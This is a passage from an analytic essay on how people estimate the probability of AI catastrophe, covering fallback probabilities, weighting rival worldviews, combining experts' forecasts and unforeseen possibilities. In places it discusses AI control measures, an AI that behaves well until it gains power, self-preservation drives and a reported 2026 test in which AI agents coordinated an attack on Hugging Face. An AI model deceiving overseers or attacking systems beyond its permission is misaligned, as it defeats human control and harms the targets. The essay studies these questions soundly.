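Nobody has measured how reliable such arguments are, and published error rates don't show that the moderates are right. If the pessimist's argument had only a 1 percent chance of being flawed, the top of the range from the retraction study, she could still put the probability of catastrophe at 98 percent. Moderates have to claim that reasoning about machines nobody has built fails much more often than biomedical papers get retracted. Sempere (2023), in *My highly personal skepticism braindump on existential risk from artificial intelligence*, gives some grounds for that claim. He worries about long chains of reasoning with imperfect concepts, and about selection effects in which arguments people discover and pass on. He still thinks the risk is important, but he thinks something is going wrong when people treat catastrophe as nearly certain.

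The other number, the fallback, can matter just as much:

| Fallback probability | Total if the argument is 85% likely to be sound | Soundness needed for 90% | Soundness needed for 95% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 86% | 90% | 96% |
| 30% | 89% | 87% | 94% |
| 50% | 92% | 82% | 92% |
| 70% | 95% | 69% | 86% |
| 80% | 96% | 53% | 79% |
| 90% | 98% | 0% | 56% |

All rows assume that the argument, if sound, makes catastrophe 99 percent likely. If a pessimist would still put catastrophe at 80 percent were her argument unsound, she needs only slightly more than 50 percent confidence in the argument to reach 90 percent overall. If she would still put it at 90 percent, she doesn't need the argument at all. Two people who agree about how fallible humans are can therefore disagree about whether catastrophe is nearly certain, because they differ on how likely it is if the argument fails.

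*Uncertainty about the future does not imply that AGI will go well*, a post by an AI safety researcher whose own probability of catastrophe does not exceed 90 percent, argues that general uncertainty is not a reason to expect a good outcome. It contrasts modern aviation, where accidents are rare and usually take several independent failures, with a new computer program, which usually crashes the first time anyone runs it. Similarly, a company's head of computer security who believes the system is insecure would find little comfort in being told that they don't fully understand it. Whether AI is more like the airliner or the program is an engineering question, and general remarks about human fallibility can't answer it.

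But it's easy to set the fallback too high by forgetting to give up the premise that turned out to be wrong. One commenter under the post objected that failure by default requires a model in which mistakes produce a superintelligence with a more or less random, unfriendly goal, and that critics dispute exactly this model. Another compared the situation to a huge bomb made from a hypothetical chemical. Explaining how hard the bomb would be to defuse doesn't address the doubt that lowers the estimate, which is whether anyone could make the chemical or whether it would react at all. A pessimist who says "even if I'm wrong, we are probably dead" may be considering only mistakes that leave her main assumptions intact.

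Another question in the post is why uncertainty should cap an estimate at, say, 80 percent rather than 1 percent or 0.1 percent. Under the formula, when the fallback is near zero, the cap is roughly the probability that the argument is sound. Someone who caps the estimate at 80 percent therefore thinks the argument has about an 80 percent chance of being sound, while a cap of 1 percent means thinking it is almost certainly flawed. Moderates who use the objection ought to say how likely they think the argument is to be sound.

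### Has the pessimist already allowed for this?

In *How can one rationally have very high or very low probabilities*, shminux (2023) asked LessWrong readers how anyone could be so sure in a field that hasn't yet agreed on its basic concepts. One commenter gave a "fuzzy" estimate of 90 percent or more and said this already included about 10 percent for errors in the overall model. The commenter thought this allowance was about as likely to be too large as too small.

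If an argument for AI catastrophe has a 10 percent chance of being flawed, and catastrophe is 99 percent likely if it is sound, the total probability stays above 90 percent as long as catastrophe is more than 9 percent likely when the argument is flawed. If that last figure is 30 percent, the total is about 92 percent. So an estimate a little above 90 percent isn't evidence that someone ignored the chance of being wrong. To criticize it, a skeptic has to argue that the chance of a flaw is well above 10 percent.

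The safety researcher's post describes a similar discount for different reasons. In its example, with numbers offered only as an illustration, a person's model gives 99 percent, and the person lowers this to 90 to allow for surprises. The person also says that the model is "almost certainly wrong". If we take that literally, the 99 percent hardly affects the final estimate, and the 90 comes almost entirely from what the person expects if the model is wrong. That expectation depends on a judgment that most technical surprises would be bad, and that good ones, such as unexpected progress in reading AI systems' internal workings or a much stronger government response, add up to only about 10 percent. A moderate would do better to challenge that judgment than to repeat that models can be wrong.

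Readers may apply the discount twice. If the pessimist has already gone from 99 percent to 89, and a reader applies the same 85 percent soundness and 30 percent fallback to the 89, the result is 80, although nobody has learned anything new. Something like this probably happens quite often. One commenter on Sempere's post described deferring "at a discount" to knowledgeable people with high estimates, and ended up near 5 percent. That is sensible if those people report only what their own arguments imply, but too harsh if they have already adjusted for doubt about those arguments. For example, readers should discount only the higher of Hinton's two estimates, which is his own impression, because the lower one already allows for disagreement. The commenter also suspected that discounting gives pessimists an incentive to state more extreme figures, so that their readers end up closer to what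 the pessimists believe.

If you can doubt an argument, you can also doubt your estimate of how doubtful it is, and so on. But it can't be right to apply the same discount at every level. That would lower the pessimist's probability from 89 percent to 80, then 72, and eventually to her fallback of 30, whatever her evidence, which would make all argument pointless.

Doubts about the discount can go in either direction, so they don't automatically lower her total further. The chance of a flaw might be 5 percent or 25 percent. If she finds these equally likely and her fallback is the same in both cases, the average is still 15 percent and her total is still 89 percent. She should lower it only if she has reason to think she has been too generous to her argument. Ord and his co-authors apply a similar test to their own method, which shows that doubting their correction makes it smaller but doesn't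 cancel it. Even if there were a 90 percent chance that the method was wrong, so that readers should take the one-in-a-billion report at face value, the remaining 10 percent would still raise the estimate to about one in ten million.

Max Harms, an alignment researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, gives a different reply in *Bentham's Bulldog is wrong about AI risk*. He says that Yudkowsky and Soares's book argues for its conditional claim about superintelligence, but doesn't argue that readers should be more than 90 percent sure of it. He thinks a non-expert who finishes the book as pessimistic as Yudkowsky and Soares is probably making a mistake, because one book on a controversial topic shouldn't make anyone extremely confident. He attributes his own pessimism to years of looking for solutions without finding any. He is right that a claim can be true when the public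 evidence for it is incomplete. But anyone who publishes a figure above 90 percent is also making a claim about confidence, and other people can't put much weight on years of private effort they can't check.

### The floor under low estimates

The same formula limits optimists. Since neither product can be negative, the total can never be lower than the second one:

P(X) ≥ P(X|not A) × P(not A)

An optimist's argument might put the probability of catastrophe at 0.01 percent if it is sound. If she shares the pessimist's other numbers, an 85 percent chance that her argument is sound and a fallback estimate of 30 percent if it is not, her total is about 4.5 percent, 450 times her argument's figure. To stay at 0.01 percent, the upper limit of LeCun's estimate, she would need a fallback no higher than 0.01 percent.

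*Against If Anyone Builds It Everyone Dies* gives a less extreme example. Suppose you start at 1 percent, then decide that this figure is 90 percent likely to be right, with a 2 percent chance that the right figure is 30 percent and an 8 percent chance that it is zero. Your estimate rises to 1.5 percent, even though you think zero is four times as likely as 30, because there is much more room above 1 percent than below it. The post, which puts extinction or disempowerment by misaligned AI at 2.6 percent, rejects near-certainty in both directions. Harms thinks it should apply more of this caution to its own estimate, because the story in which humans stay in power also depends on assumptions that could fail, including some that nobody has thought of.

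One worry about the floor is that it makes everything look dangerous, since nobody can prove that dropping a pencil won't end the world. Ord and his co-authors reply that, without a plausible mechanism, not dropping the pencil is just as likely to end the world, so the possibility gives no reason to act either way. AI is different because people have proposed mechanisms by which building a superintelligence would kill everyone, but no comparable mechanisms by which not building one would.

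Changing the fallback probability lets one side claim more certainty and the other less. With a fallback of 1 percent, the pessimist's estimate in the example falls to 84 percent, while the optimist can go as low as 0.15 percent, which is still fifteen times LeCun's limit. With a fallback of 90 percent, the pessimist can say 98 percent, but an optimist who is just as sure of her own argument must accept a risk of at least 13.5 percent.

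## Must every credible worldview predict catastrophe?

The fallback probability covers everything that could be true if the pessimist's argument fails. Most people who reject her argument have a definite picture of AI to put in its place, so we can split the fallback up and look at the parts. A worldview, in this sense, is a broad picture of how AI will develop that carries its own probability of catastrophe. Someone who is unsure which worldview is right can give each one a weight, meaning the probability that it is the right one, and take the weighted average:

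P(catastrophe) = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + w₃p₃ + …

The weights w add up to 1, and each p is the probability of catastrophe if that worldview is right. The earlier two-term formula is the same calculation with only two possibilities, a sound argument and a flawed one.

### How much weight a rival can have

A person who puts catastrophe at 95 percent has only 5 percent left for survival. If s is the probability of survival under a worldview, or 1 − p, then:

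w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + w₃s₃ + … ≤ 0.05

No term can be negative, so no single term can exceed 0.05. If catastrophe is 30 percent likely under a worldview, and survival 70 percent, that worldview's weight can be at most 0.05 / 0.70, or about 7 percent. The weight can be that high only if catastrophe is certain under every other worldview. If catastrophe is 99 percent likely under the others, the limit falls to 5.8 percent, and if it is 97 percent likely, to 3 percent.

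| Probability of catastrophe under the worldview | Largest weight for 90% overall | Largest weight for 95% overall | Largest weight for 99% overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10.1% | 5.1% | 1.0% |
| 10% | 11.1% | 5.6% | 1.1% |
| 30% | 14.3% | 7.1% | 1.4% |
| 50% | 20% | 10% | 2% |
| 80% | 50% | 25% | 5% |
| 90% | 100% | 50% | 10% |

The limits in the first two rows are nearly the same. A pessimist therefore gains very little by showing that an optimistic worldview should carry a 10 percent risk instead of 1 percent. She has to show that the worldview itself is very unlikely to be right.

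A person can be nearly certain of catastrophe without thinking that every worldview predicts it, but every worldview to which she gives appreciable weight must make catastrophe likely. If her overall estimate is 95 percent and she gives one worldview 20 percent of the weight, catastrophe must be at least 75 percent likely under that worldview. Several worldviews with little weight can also matter together. If five worldviews each have 3 percent of the weight and a 30 percent risk of catastrophe, they alone add 10.5 percentage points to the chance of avoiding it, so her overall estimate must be below 90 percent.

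titotal (2024), the critic who had questioned Soares about the AI's victory, describes in a draft post, *The humble cosmologist's P(doom) paradox*, a reader called Harriet who can't decide between three pictures of AI. In the first, AI rapidly improves itself without limit, and humanity almost certainly dies. In the second, AI becomes powerful slowly enough that early accidents lead to restrictions, and the risk is about 1 percent. In the third, AI is going through another period of hype, general intelligence is a century away, and the risk is one in a trillion. Harriet weights these pictures at 5, 70 and 25 percent. The first contributes almost 5 percentage points, the second 0.7 and the third practically nothing, for a total of about 5.7 percent. Nearly nine tenths of that comes from the picture she thinks least likely. To reach a total of 90 percent, she would have to raise the first picture's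 weight from 5 percent to about 90.

titotal wants Harriet to remember all three weights and not only the final number. If she reads about a gap in the world's defenses against biological weapons, for instance, the second picture becomes more dangerous, but the other two hardly change.

titotal also has doubts about averaging. In the same post, a cosmologist has no idea how likely it is that our universe is a simulation that somebody will switch off. When a journalist presses him for numbers, he puts 1 percent on each power of ten between 10⁻¹⁰⁰ and 1. His median is 10⁻⁵⁰, but his average is about 1 in 230, and the journalist prints that as his prediction. One commenter blamed the way the cosmologist had spread his belief, because the average depends heavily on the arbitrary lower limit. The commenter was right: with a lower limit of 10⁻¹⁰ the average would be ten times higher, although the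 cosmologist would know no more than before. Moderates can't get a large weight for a rival worldview out of pure ignorance either. They need to describe one that deserves it.

### AI as normal technology

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, set out the best-known rival worldview in *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025. They use "normal" to mean comparable to electricity or the internet, which changed a great deal, but over decades and under human control.

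Narayanan and Kapoor expect slow change because a new AI method has no large effect until people have built products with it and organizations have changed how they work. Electricity did little for productivity for nearly forty years after Edison's first central power station, until factory owners redesigned their buildings and production lines around it. Narayanan and Kapoor expect even slower adoption where mistakes are dangerous, and mention a sepsis-detection program that did well in its developer's tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals.

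They also think the thing to worry about is power, the ability to change one's surroundings, rather than "intelligence". They argue that humans have always gained power through tools, and they see no useful sense in which AI would be more intelligent than people using AI. As a test, they predict that AI will not do meaningfully better than trained human teams at forecasting events such as elections, or at persuading people to act against their own interests.

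Pessimists assume that a sufficiently capable AI will gain power, so they think avoiding catastrophe depends entirely on aligning it. Narayanan and Kapoor would rather stop it from gaining power. They propose audits, constant monitoring, strict limits on what each system can access, and mechanisms that halt a system when it crosses a safety threshold. They expect companies to give AI important tasks only after it has done well at less important ones, so if a robot told to fetch paperclips as fast as possible stole them, its makers would shut it down and redesign it long before giving it important work.

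An AI that behaved well only until it had enough power would pass those early tests. Narayanan and Kapoor consider such deception an engineering problem and point out that defenders can examine the system's internals and use other AI to help detect it. Pessimists think a superintelligence would defeat those checks, and much of the disagreement about safety is over whether it would.

Narayanan and Kapoor call catastrophic misalignment a "speculative" risk, meaning that the true risk may be zero and that research could determine whether it is. They compare it to an asteroid that astronomers gave a 2 percent chance of hitting the Earth in 2032, until further measurements settled the question. But the 2 percent estimate was sensible before those measurements were available. Someone can likewise estimate the risk of catastrophe by averaging over one worldview in which it is near zero and another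 in which it is very high.

Narayanan and Kapoor give no probability for catastrophe, because they think such numbers have no basis without similar past cases or a precise model. Anyone averaging their worldview with others therefore has to choose a figure for it. The figure should probably be low but not zero, since they leave out military AI and admit that they don't know what comes after the period they describe. If it is 2 percent, a pessimist who wants to stay at 95 percent overall can give this worldview a weight of at most about 5 percent.

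Their September 2025 follow-up, *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, clarifies which parts of their case bear on safety. They claim that controlling AI without aligning it doesn't seem "particularly hard". They also concede that if they are wrong, they will probably be wrong "wholesale", and that this is more likely if AI becomes able to improve itself. They say their economic and safety arguments overlap very little, so a reader can accept one set and reject the other.

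The journalist Derek Thompson agreed that AI would affect jobs slowly but thought its risks called for extraordinary government action. In May 2026 Kapoor and Narayanan replied in the newsletter they had renamed after their essay, *AI as Normal Technology*. They wrote that their argument about misuse depends on whether AI helps defenders more than attackers, and on how much society invests in its defenses. It doesn't depend on slow adoption, they wrote, because attackers don't have to wait for organizations to change. A misaligned AI wouldn't have to wait either. So evidence that companies are adopting AI slowly, which has persuaded many of the essay's readers, is only a weak reason to expect survival.

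The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* disputes Narayanan and Kapoor's safety arguments as well as their economic ones. The paper, whose writers also produced *AI 2027*, a scenario of very rapid progress, rejects the claims that control is enough without alignment, that superintelligence is meaningless or impossible, and that people can set speculative risks aside. A 2026 incident gave these objections some support. During OpenAI's internal security tests, a swarm of AI agents coordinated a successful attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, according to the technology newsletter Platformer. Narayanan and Kapoor expect most risks to arise after deployment, but this one arose before it. The attack makes control look harder than they suggested, though it left many of the defenses they have in mind untested.

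### Superintelligence that goes well

Another rival worldview shares much more of the pessimists' picture. In *The Economics of p(doom)*, Growiec and Prettner (2026) arrange published views of advanced AI from abundance to human extinction. Many economists are in the middle and think both the hopes and the fears are greatly exaggerated, a view close to Narayanan and Kapoor's. At the abundant end, machines do every economically valuable task better than humans, so human labor no longer limits growth. The economy can then grow about as fast as the stock of computers and robots, which could mean 20 to 30 percent a year if past trends in computing continue.

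Growiec and Prettner expect competition to push people into handing important decisions to AI, because anyone who kept slow human decision-makers would fall behind. They also expect this to be irreversible. The outcome can still be very good if the AI's goals match what is good for humans in the long run, but they consider alignment hard and want much more spending on it. Anyone who expects a very good outcome has to think that engineers can find and correct bad goals in time, perhaps because, as Kraus pointed out, engineers can run tests and change course, which evolution could not.

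This worldview makes catastrophe harder to define. If a benevolent AI permanently runs the world and nobody can overrule it, humans have lost control of the future, even if they are all rich and happy. A person's total probability of catastrophe therefore depends on whether they count this outcome as one.

The two rival worldviews also respond differently to evidence and to conditions. Suppose a reader gives the pessimist worldview 60 percent of the weight, and normal technology and successful superintelligence 20 percent each. If somebody then builds a system smarter than all of humanity, Narayanan and Kapoor's normal technology worldview was badly wrong, and its share passes to the other two. Dividing that share in proportion to their existing weights gives the pessimist worldview 75 percent and successful superintelligence 25 percent. If the risk of catastrophe is 99 percent under the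 first and 20 percent under the second, the reader's estimate is then about 79 percent. Narayanan and Kapoor's arguments therefore weaken the conditional claim in Yudkowsky and Soares's book less than they weaken an overall estimate. But the condition doesn't rule out the worldview in which superintelligence goes well, so pessimists need a separate argument against it.

### Two camps among researchers

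*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) gives evidence that experts do hold such different pictures. It reports a survey of 111 people with graduate training or professional experience in machine learning. Field emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had published at a leading AI conference, and about 10 percent responded. Two thirds of the respondents were academics, 16 percent worked in industry and 9 percent in AI safety.

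Field asked how well they knew eight technical concepts, four from machine learning and four from AI safety. He also asked how far they agreed with nine statements he had based on the most common objections in 42 earlier interviews with AI researchers. He then had each person read one of four short texts, chosen at random, and asked about the statements again. The texts included a warning by the computer scientist Stuart Russell and an ordinary news article that didn't mention extinction.

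The answers formed two clusters. In one, which Field calls "AI as controllable tool", people tended to agree that future AI will have no goals of its own, that we can always turn it off if it behaves badly, and that talk of catastrophe is overstated. In the other, "AI as uncontrollable agent", they tended to expect advanced AI to develop a drive to preserve itself, and to think that technical researchers should worry about catastrophe. The readings changed people's views only slightly, and the changes were not statistically significant.

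But these clusters are correlations between answers, and many people don't fit neatly into one camp. Overall, 77 percent agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, while 43 percent agreed that such risks are generally overstated. If the same people answered both questions, at least a fifth agreed with both. Field didn't ask for probabilities of catastrophe, so nobody can use his results to set the weights or estimate the risk under each worldview.

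People who knew less about AI safety were less worried. Among those who knew the term "scalable oversight" (ways for humans to supervise AI more capable than themselves), 15 percent agreed that we can always turn AI off, compared with 41 percent of the rest. Field suggests that some skepticism comes from not knowing the research. He may be right, but people who are already worried are more likely to read about the subject, and the roughly ten safety researchers in the sample know the terms because of their jobs. The correlation between knowing one central concept and thinking the risks are overstated was only −0.23, which accounts for about 5 percent of the variation in answers.

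### Averaging worldviews and averaging people

A group's estimate also depends on how we combine its members' numbers. If three members give probabilities of 99, 99 and 10 percent, the plain average is about 69 percent. Another method is to take the geometric mean of the odds. The odds are 99, 99 and 1/9, their product is 1,089, and the cube root of that is about 10.3. This corresponds to a probability of about 91 percent, which is much closer to certainty than the plain average.

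The plain average is correct if the three numbers come from three equally likely worldviews, exactly one of which is right. If three urns have 99, 99 and 10 black balls in every hundred, a ball drawn from an urn picked at random will be black 69 percent of the time, and anyone who bets as if the chance were 91 percent will lose money. Harriet's example shows how badly the geometric mean of the odds can go wrong. If we put her first picture at 99 percent and use her weights, it gives about 0.005 percent. That can't be right for someone who thinks there is a 5 percent chance that humanity is almost certainly doomed.

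Narayanan and Kapoor's remark that they would be wrong "wholesale" is a reason to treat their worldview as a separate urn. The limits on weights given above depend on treating it that way, and a pessimist can't avoid them by switching to the geometric mean.

The choice is less clear when the numbers come from three people who have each already weighed all the worldviews. Many people who combine forecasts then prefer the geometric mean of the odds, because it gives more credit to the evidence that a confident person may have. Another advantage is that if everyone agrees that new evidence multiplies the odds by nine, the group's odds are also multiplied by nine. The odds implied by the plain average change by some other factor unless we also adjust each person's weight.

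The drawback of taking the geometric mean of the odds is that one extreme estimate can dominate the result. If the 99.999999 percent that people attribute to Yampolskiy is combined with two estimates of 10 percent, this method gives 99 percent, while a plain average gives 40. A single estimate of 0.01 percent, LeCun's upper limit, also pulls two estimates of 99 percent down to about 50. Anyone who uses this method should first check whether the most extreme person has evidence that strong.

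### Does disagreement count as evidence?

Pessimists can reply that we should weigh a worldview by its arguments and the accuracy of its predictions, not by how many people believe it. This is a good reply. In Field's survey, 63 percent of respondents had at most heard of instrumental convergence, the idea that AI systems with very different goals would all seek things like self-preservation and resources. This idea is central to the pessimists' case, and people who have never studied an argument can't provide much evidence about whether it is sound.

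But some people know the arguments well and still disagree. Narayanan and Kapoor had taken part in eight to ten moderated conversations with people from the other camp in the year before their follow-up. Christiano and Carlsmith have worked on the same problems as the pessimists, and their published estimates are far below 90 percent. Philosophers call people who are equally competent and well informed about a question epistemic peers. If two careful accountants add up the same column and get different totals, each has a reason to doubt her own sum even before anyone finds the mistake. Similarly, a pessimist whose peers reject an argument learns something about how reliably people like her judge such arguments. She can't cancel that evidence by rereading the argument and finding it just as convincing.

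How far she should move depends on how much better she thinks her own judgment is. Suppose her own reasoning gives 97 percent, while the median among the safety leaders surveyed in February 2026 is 25 percent. If she weights the two views equally, the plain average is 61 percent and the geometric mean of the odds gives 77 percent. To stay at 90 percent, she has to think her judgment is considerably better than theirs, because she can give their view at most about 10 percent of the weight with the first method, or 28 percent with the second.

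A pessimist may have reasons to discount people who give lower estimates. Some of them work for AI companies and have an interest in believing that the work can be safe. Some may have lowered their estimates out of respect for colleagues, in which case their answers are not independent judgments. She can also argue that they have never properly understood her position. Narayanan and Kapoor agree that it is hard to understand one worldview while committed to another, and that opposing worldviews can each seem almost true by definition to the people who hold them. But the pessimist may have misunderstood her rivals for the same reason, so her impression that their view is obviously wrong is weak evidence against it.

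Narayanan and Kapoor also report that as more data on AI adoption come in, each side becomes more certain of its own interpretation. At least one side must be misreading the data. A pessimist who wants to give the other side almost no weight needs a reason that doesn't depend on her own worldview, and the best one would be a result that the two sides had predicted differently. If AI clearly outperformed trained teams at forecasting elections, for example, she could fairly take weight away from the view that AI is a normal technology. She would still have to decide how to divide that weight between her own worldview and the one in which superintelligence arrives and people do well.

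## Can possibilities nobody has thought of be given a probability?

The weights on a set of worldviews should add up to 1 only if one of those worldviews must be right. They could all be wrong, because AI might develop in a way that nobody has described yet. Philosophers of science call this possibility the catch-all. Leaving it out means giving it a probability of zero. Anyone who includes it has to decide how probable it is, and how probable catastrophe would be if it were true, without knowing what it contains.

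### The catch-all problem

For a single theory T and some evidence E, Bayes' rule takes this form:

P(T|E) = P(E|T) × P(T) / P(E)

The probability of the evidence, P(E), is the sum of how likely the evidence is under each theory that might be true, weighted by that theory's probability. The sum has to include a catch-all, the hypothesis that the true theory is one nobody has thought of. But nobody can derive predictions from a theory that hasn't been formulated, so nobody can work out how likely the evidence is if the catch-all is true.

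In 1859 the astronomer Urbain Le Verrier reported that Mercury's orbit was turning slightly faster than Newton's theory of gravity predicted. An astronomer who divided all her confidence among an unseen planet, a ring of small bodies near the Sun and a wrong value for the mass of Venus would have been certain that one of the three was right. The correct explanation was Einstein's general theory of relativity, which he completed in 1915.

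The philosopher Wesley Salmon suggested in 1990 that scientists compare theories with each other. P(E) then cancels out, so the astronomer can call the planet three times as likely as the ring without knowing anything about the catch-all. Likewise, a pessimist can say that catastrophe is about 32 times as likely as survival among the futures she has described. But to turn those odds into a probability of 97 percent, she has to assume that she has described every possible future.

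The philosopher Kyle Stanford argues in *Exceeding Our Grasp* (2006) that scientists' lists of possible theories have often been incomplete. Scientists frequently accept a theory because they have ruled out its rivals, which works only if the true theory was among those they considered. Darwin, for example, thought that every part of the body sheds tiny particles, which collect in the reproductive organs and pass to the offspring. According to Stanford, Darwin never considered that parent and child might be alike because the same inherited material had shaped them both. Later biologists did, and their theory fitted the evidence Darwin had at least as well as his own theory did.

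A pessimist who has examined and rejected every survival plan she knows of is also reasoning by elimination. Stanford's history is a reason for her to reserve a sizable probability for futures nobody has thought of, but it doesn't establish how large that probability should be or whether those futures are good.

### What to do when a new possibility turns up

The economists Edi Karni and Marie-Louise Vierø proposed in 2013 that people who discover a possibility they had been unaware of should make room for it by shrinking all their old probabilities in the same proportion. If the pessimist gives catastrophe 97 percent and survival 3 percent, and then gives 10 percent to a new possibility, the old figures become 87.3 and 2.7 percent, and their ratio stays the same. The rule doesn't determine how much probability the new possibility should get. In later work, Karni and Vierø also allowed for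 people who expect to make such discoveries but can't say what they will be.

*Beyond Uncertainty* (2021), by the philosophers Katie Steele and Orri Stefánsson, argues that the ratios between the probabilities of known possibilities shouldn't always stay the same when a new possibility comes to mind. In one example, you see your partner, who said she had to work that evening, entering your best friend's house, and you suspect an affair. Then somebody suggests that the two may be planning a surprise party for you. This new explanation makes an affair much less likely compared with an innocent friendship, although you had already considered both. Similarly, a pessimist who first hears of a promising way to check an AI's goals may have to revise the relative odds of futures she had already listed. Setting aside 10 percent for unforeseen possibilities doesn't allow for such a revision.

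### The car that won't start

Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein (1978), in *Fault Trees*, tested how well people allow for possibilities missing from a list. A fault tree is a diagram that sorts the ways a system can fail into branches. Theirs covered a car that won't start, with branches for the battery, the starting system, the fuel system, the ignition system, other engine problems, mischief, and "all other problems". College students estimated how many of every 100 starting failures fell under each branch.

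Some students saw the whole tree, and others saw it with three branches missing. The instructions warned all of them that the named branches probably didn't cover everything. If the second group had allowed properly for the missing branches, they would have added the full share that the first group gave those branches to "all other problems". *Facts vs. Fears* (Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, 1980) reports all the results except the last column, which follows from its figures.

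| Who, and which branches were missing | "All other", full tree | "All other", shortened tree | Consistent answer | Share of missing probability moved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Students; starting, ignition, mischief | 7.8% | 14.0% | 46.8% | 16% |
| Students; battery, fuel, engine | 7.8% | 22.7% | 61.1% | 28% |
| Mechanics; starting, ignition, mischief | 6.0% | 21.5% | 44.1% | 41% |

Most of the missing probability went to the branches people could still see. In the first group of students, for instance, the battery's share rose from 26 to 43 percent. Slovic and colleagues call the mechanics, who averaged about 15 years' experience, almost as insensitive as ordinary people. That seems a little harsh, since the mechanics moved 41 percent of the missing probability to the catch-all branch, while students with the same tree moved 16 percent. However, only 29 mechanics took part.

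These results count against optimists as well as pessimists. In a follow-up study, people who saw a shortened tree also thought it less likely that a car would fail to start, whatever the cause. Similarly, someone who knows only a few of the ways AI could cause a catastrophe may underestimate the total risk.

### What later studies found

Doctors make the same mistake. In *Probability Judgment in Medicine* (1995), Redelmeier, Koehler and colleagues described a young woman with abdominal pain to 59 hospital doctors. Half of them gave probabilities for two diagnoses and "none of the above", which received 50 percent on average. The others were also shown three more diagnoses, and gave those three plus "none of the above" a total of 69 percent, although together these covered the same illnesses as the first group's "none of the above".

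Redelmeier and colleagues explain this with support theory, the theory that people assign probabilities to descriptions of events and usually give more detailed descriptions higher probabilities. When they divided a heart patient's future into four periods and asked different doctors about each, the average answers added up to 164 percent. But when they asked medical students about only two outcomes, surviving the hospital stay or dying during it, the averages added up to 99 percent. So people overestimate the possibilities that are spelled out for them, not every possibility they are asked about.

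*Auditor Probability Judgments* (2003) reports that splitting one hypothesis into four equivalent ones more than doubled the probability that experienced auditors gave it. The effect is robust, according to *From Confidence to Spillover Effects* (2026), but Steven Sloman and colleagues found in 2004 that atypical examples can lower the judged probability instead. If a pessimist describes twenty ways for AI to kill everyone and then mentions that "somehow we might survive", her readers will probably overestimate the probability of catastrophe. A moderate could push them the other way with twenty detailed stories of survival.

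Psychologists have disagreed about the cause. Russo and Kolzow (1994), in *WHERE IS THE FAULT IN FAULT-TREES*, tested whether people fail to think of the missing causes, are unsure which branch a cause belongs to, or trust the list to include everything important. Fox and Clemen (2005), in *Subjective probability assessment in decision analysis*, suggest that people start by giving every item on a list equal probability and then adjust too little. If so, someone who lists nine AI scenarios and adds "other" will start by giving "other" 10 percent, only because the list has ten items.

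Fox and Clemen found a smaller bias among people who knew the subject better, but even leading experts in decision analysis showed it. *Ease of Recall vs Recalled Evidence in Judgment* also reports that people who knew more about the field were more accurate but still didn't adjust fully.

### How much difference the catch-all makes

Suppose catastrophe makes up 97 percent of the futures a pessimist has listed. She keeps 10 percent for futures she hasn't thought of, and assumes that half of those are catastrophes:

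0.97 × 0.90 + 0.50 × 0.10 = 0.923

Her estimate is still above 92 percent. It would fall below 90 percent only if fewer than 27 percent of the unlisted futures were bad.

| Kept for unlisted futures | Total if 20% of them are bad | Total if 50% are bad | Total if 80% are bad |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 93% | 95% | 96% |
| 10% | 89% | 92% | 95% |
| 20% | 82% | 88% | 94% |
| 30% | 74% | 83% | 92% |

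The size of the catch-all could well be wrong. In the fault-tree experiments, people gave "all other problems" only a half to a third of the probability that consistency required. If the pessimist's 10 percent is too small by the same factor, her total with an even split falls to between 81 and 87 percent. But the experimenters had removed some of the most important branches on purpose, and nobody knows whether the list of AI futures has gaps that large.

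The result of an even split depends on how you describe the outcomes, so the split isn't neutral. If you divide the unlisted futures equally between "extinct", "alive but powerless" and "alive and in control", two thirds are catastrophes and the total probability of catastrophe is 94 percent.

The way the pessimist made her list is a better guide. If she has spent years collecting ways for AI to kill people, she has probably overlooked more good futures than bad ones. The philosopher Leonard Dung has pointed out that there may be survival stories nobody has told. If she has searched just as hard for ways to survive, she has less reason to think she missed many. There may also be unlisted routes to catastrophe. Nobody in 1900 could have listed nuclear war as a danger, and a superintelligence might find methods of attack that humans never would. These considerations don't settle how to split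 the probability of unlisted outcomes between survival and catastrophe, but anyone who wants to justify a probability of catastrophe above 90 percent has to take a position on it.

### Giving a range instead of a number

Some philosophers and statisticians think it is a mistake to choose a split without evidence for it, and would give a range of probabilities instead. If the pessimist keeps 10 percent for the unlisted futures and refuses to divide it, her estimate runs from 87.3 percent, if they are all good, to 97.3 percent, if they are all bad. If the probability of the unlisted futures could be anything from 5 to 30 percent, the range runs from 68 to 98 percent. On this view she can claim near-certainty only if the whole range is above 90 percent, which here requires giving the unlisted futures about 7 percent or less.

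Lohn (2026), in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, makes a related proposal for policymakers. He works at the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a policy research centre at Georgetown University. His main example is a six-sided die of which you have seen only three sides, one with a star and two blank. He distinguishes three figures:

- Belief is the strength of the evidence for an outcome. You know of one star on six sides, so your belief in rolling a star is 1/6.
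- Plausibility is what remains after you subtract the evidence against it. Only two sides are definitely blank, so the plausibility of a star is 4/6.
- Probability, as he calculates it, is 1/3, because one of the three sides you have seen has a star.

Lohn proposes that experts estimating the risk from AI divide 100 percent among certainty that catastrophe will happen, certainty that it won't, and ignorance. He calculates the probability of catastrophe by dividing the first figure by the sum of the first two, so an estimate of 95 percent could mean either 95, 5 and 0 or 1.9, 0.1 and 98. An expert who gives the second set of figures has hardly any evidence either way, and policymakers ought to know that.

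But his formula assumes that the unseen sides of the die are like the ones you have seen. The pessimist would assign 87.3 percent to catastrophe, 2.7 percent to no catastrophe and 10 percent to the catch-all. His formula would give her a 97 percent probability of catastrophe, the same as if she had no catch-all. Her belief of 87.3 percent and plausibility of 97.3 percent are more informative.

Combining experts' views is also difficult with this method. Lohn considers two independent experts who are 15 and 20 percent certain of catastrophe. If the rest is ignorance, their combined belief in catastrophe is 32 percent and its plausibility is 100 percent. If the rest is certainty of no catastrophe, one standard rule gives 4.2 percent for both belief and plausibility. Lohn admits that the available rules can produce strange results, and that experts may be worse at estimating belief than probability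 because they have had less practice. He recommends that policymakers keep asking for probabilities, and also ask how strong the evidence is for and against.

### Should governments ignore such estimates?

Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) go further in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, arguing that governments should not restrict people's freedom based on such forecasts. They don't object to the forecasts as research.

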